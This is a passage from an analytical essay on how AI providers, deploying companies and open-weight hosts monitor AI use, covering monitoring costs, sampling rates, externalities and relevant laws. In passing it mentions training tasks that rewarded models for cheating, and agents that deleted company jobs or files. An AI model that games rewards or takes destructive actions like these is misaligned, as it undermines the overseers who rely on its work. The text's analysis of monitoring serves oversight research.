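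OpenAI and Anthropic are now building systems that look for patterns across requests while the customer keeps control of the data. OpenAI's system sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. Anthropic's sends the signal to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads it, so the customer has to provide staff to review it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

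Warning the customer makes sense if someone has stolen its account, because the customer is the victim and can check its own records. It helps much less if the customer is the one misusing the model. It also shifts the human review to organisations that may have nobody trained for it. A firm with 100,000 agent sessions a day and a flag rate of 0.05 percent would get 50 flags a day, which would take about four hours to review at five minutes per flag. It would need four full-time reviewers at the 0.38 percent flag rate of Anthropic's first weapons classifiers.

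### Companies that deploy agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 leading agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related entries. For many of the agents sold to businesses, outsiders can't tell whether anyone can monitor individual runs, according to a passage quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Monitoring may exist without being documented, but customers often can't compare agents on this point.

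There is also no count of agent activity to compare monitoring with. *How are AI Agents used?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, notes how little public data there is on where and how people deploy agents. It instead analyses 177,436 tools that agents can use, published between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools show what agents are equipped to do, but calculating the share of agent activity that is monitored requires the number of runs.

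Nearly all of the agents in the *2025 AI Agent Index* depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The three providers of these models could therefore monitor a large part of this market even if the companies deploying the agents did no monitoring themselves. The providers could also attach probes to the models, which the deploying companies can't do. But they would not know a company's rules about who may approve a payment or delete a folder, so they would miss some of the harms that matter most to that company.

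### Open-weight models

Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and its developer cannot see how people use it. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet provided less than 30 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter throughout 2025. Their share peaked in August and then declined. Most buyers evidently valued something the benchmarks did not measure.

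That figure is now out of date, at least for OpenRouter. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) puts the open-weight share at 69.1 percent of tokens from named models in one week around the start of June. The shift was under way before the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). On Vercel's marketplace, the share was 29 percent in mid-2026. Both marketplaces serve mainly developers, who can switch models easily, so neither figure describes AI use as a whole.

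Spending figures understate the use of open-weight models. If open-weight tokens cost a tenth as much as closed ones, a 69.1 percent share of tokens would be only 18 percent of spending.

Companies could still monitor much of this use, because an open-weight model on a marketplace runs on a host's servers, where the host can read the text and attach probes. The number of such hosts that Demirer and colleagues tracked grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. A host that added delays or refused requests could lose customers to a rival offering the same model.

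For these hosts, the cost of the monitor can be an obstacle. The separate classifier in the *Constitutional Classifiers++* study needs about 8 billion arithmetic operations per token and gpt-oss-120b needs about 10 billion, so running the classifier on all traffic would add nearly 80 percent to the host's computing. A probe would add almost no computing, but someone would have to train one for each model, and a host with thin margins has little reason to pay for that.

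Marketplaces can't count the people and companies that run open-weight models on their own hardware, and there is no reliable estimate of how many tokens they process. A rough calculation suggests the amount could be substantial. Ornn's more realistic estimate for gpt-oss-120b, 64 cents per million output tokens, implies that a chip rented for about $3.10 an hour generates almost 5 million output tokens in that time. A thousand such chips would generate about 3.5 trillion a month. OpenRouter was handling about 100 trillion tokens a month in May, including input tokens.

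Some organisations self-host models for reasons other than avoiding oversight. A hospital might do so to keep patient records private, and it would then have better access for monitoring than any customer of a closed model. It could read activations, keep every log and run a second open-weight model as a monitor without sending data to anyone. Cheaper inference would help it do this, but someone who downloaded a model to write malware would turn the monitor off however little it cost.

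### Is cost the obstacle?

Anthropic's sampling rates suggest that price has some effect on how much gets monitored. For the most common agent software, the company runs its cheaper monitor on every long-reasoning response but only samples the tool calls for which a monitor has to read the whole conversation. It samples other traffic with both monitors. In the earlier 50-step example, a monitor that rereads everything without caching costs 178 percent as much as the agent, which few companies would pay for every run.

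If budget were the only limit on monitoring, falling prices would eventually remove it. The next table assumes that the operator spends the same amount each year on a monitor of the same ability, and that the monitor's price falls by a factor of five each year.

| Coverage now | Fall in price needed for full coverage | Years, if traffic stays the same | Years, if traffic doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
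| 25% | 4× | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 20× | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.2% | 500× | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| 0.02% | 5,000× | 5.3 | 9.3 |

If traffic grew fivefold a year, coverage would never improve.

Anthropic most likely widened its monitoring because management made it a higher priority, not because prices fell. Its sampling rates were the same in the April and August reports, though it had replaced the model behind its full-conversation monitor with a newer one. It then widened coverage within weeks of the July incidents. Anthropic is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which would address the cause of the deleted jobs more directly than a cheaper monitor.

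A much larger lapse also had little to do with price. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on conversations between its models and about 50,000 contractors giving feedback on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic could check the conversations later only because it still had transcripts. Another model reviewed these and flagged 62 conversations that weren't deliberate tests, and the company found no concerning misuse in them.

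Human attention also limits monitoring. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide each flagged case, so more inference would have produced more flags for the same reviewers. Anthropic froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for problems such as rewarding the model for cheating. In some cases, reviewers had earlier dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so the flawed tasks stayed in use.

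### Who pays and who benefits

Whoever pays for a monitor bears only part of the harm that it prevents. Economists call the rest an externality. Let H be the expected harm that monitoring a run prevents, s the share of that harm that the operator would bear, c the computing cost, and k every other cost to the operator, including review, delay and lost customers. An operator concerned only with its own costs monitors the run if

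sH > c + k

Suppose monitoring prevents an average of 50 cents of harm per run, of which the operator would bear 10 percent, or 5 cents. Suppose also that k, the non-computing cost of monitoring a run, is zero. Reading the 50-step run once costs 20 cents, so the operator doesn't do it, even though society as a whole would gain 30 cents. If the price of computing falls fivefold, reading the run costs 4 cents and the operator starts monitoring. But if k is 6 cents, the operator won't monitor even when computing is free.

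Cheaper inference therefore increases monitoring most for harms that fall largely on the operator, such as an agent deleting the company's own files, and least for harms that fall almost entirely on others, such as an attack on strangers or help with a biological weapon. Even an operator that does monitor will tend to stop improving its monitor once further improvements mainly benefit other people.

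Competition raises k. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that the storage requirement would put its business at risk, "especially if competitors do not follow", according to Axios. Five days later, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to monitor its most advanced models with zero retention. A customer who leaves for a rival is a loss to the provider but not to society, so the provider has a stronger reason to avoid monitoring than the total cost to society would justify.

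Competition can also produce better monitoring. OpenAI's system and Anthropic's customer-controlled storage were both responses to customers who wanted privacy, and either could make monitoring across multiple requests acceptable to customers who would otherwise have refused it. A provider of a closed model can make monitoring a condition of access. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to monitor reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end any run that goes out of bounds. Developers cannot enforce such a condition on someone who has already downloaded a model.

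### What the law requires

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to keep records. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, must log events automatically and allow effective human oversight. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the systems. These duties were to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, moves those dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

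An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category, and the Act's duties for organisations that use AI don't cover people who use it privately. Even when logs are kept, the Act doesn't specify what share of them a monitor has to check.

American state laws focus on the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally. They must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Neither law sets a minimum share of AI use that developers must monitor. Developers can report only the incidents they know about, so a developer that monitors less may have fewer to report.

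Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December, none of which is law. All three would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, bears most directly on the incentive to monitor because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would increase s in the formula above. Liability works poorly when nobody can trace the harm to a model or when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, and both are more likely for the worst harms. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could check claims about coverage.

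### A minimum share of computing

Another possible rule would require AI companies to use at least a fixed share of their computing for monitoring. The amount used for monitoring would then rise automatically as AI use grew, and no company could undercut its rivals by monitoring less than the minimum.

The amount of computing a monitor uses is a poor measure of the protection it provides. Anthropic's first weapons classifiers would meet a 5 percent minimum. The later probe-based system would not, because it adds only about 1 percent to computing, even though it refuses fewer harmless requests. A company could also meet the minimum by wasting tokens, for example by leaving on the reasoning mode that worsened a monitor's verdicts in Pramod and colleagues' tests.

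A 5 percent minimum would also buy very different amounts of monitoring depending on the monitoring model. For the 50-step run, 5 percent is about 15 cents. At that rate, a company could have GPT-6.2 Sol read roughly 70 percent of such runs once, or have GPT-5.6 Luna read every run seven times. A company might need to spend far more than 5 percent if it is worried about deception by a highly capable agent, or less if it runs a simple customer-service bot. The minimum would leave out human review, which is often the larger expense.

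A rule based on results would avoid most of these problems. GovAI recommends that companies report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, and what fraction of planted attacks reach human review. Regulators could set minimums for both figures, with stricter ones for agents that can reach sensitive systems, and let companies find the cheapest way to meet them. The planted attacks would have to resemble real ones, and someone independent would need to choose them, since a company could make its own test easy.

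Neither kind of rule would cover a model running on a private machine. Governments could require cloud companies to check who rents large numbers of chips, but a small open-weight model runs on hardware that people already own. Monitoring for that part of AI use has to be done by the potential victims, such as a bank that receives a fraudulent payment request or a company whose network is under attack. Cheaper inference helps there too, because they have a strong reason to pay for it.
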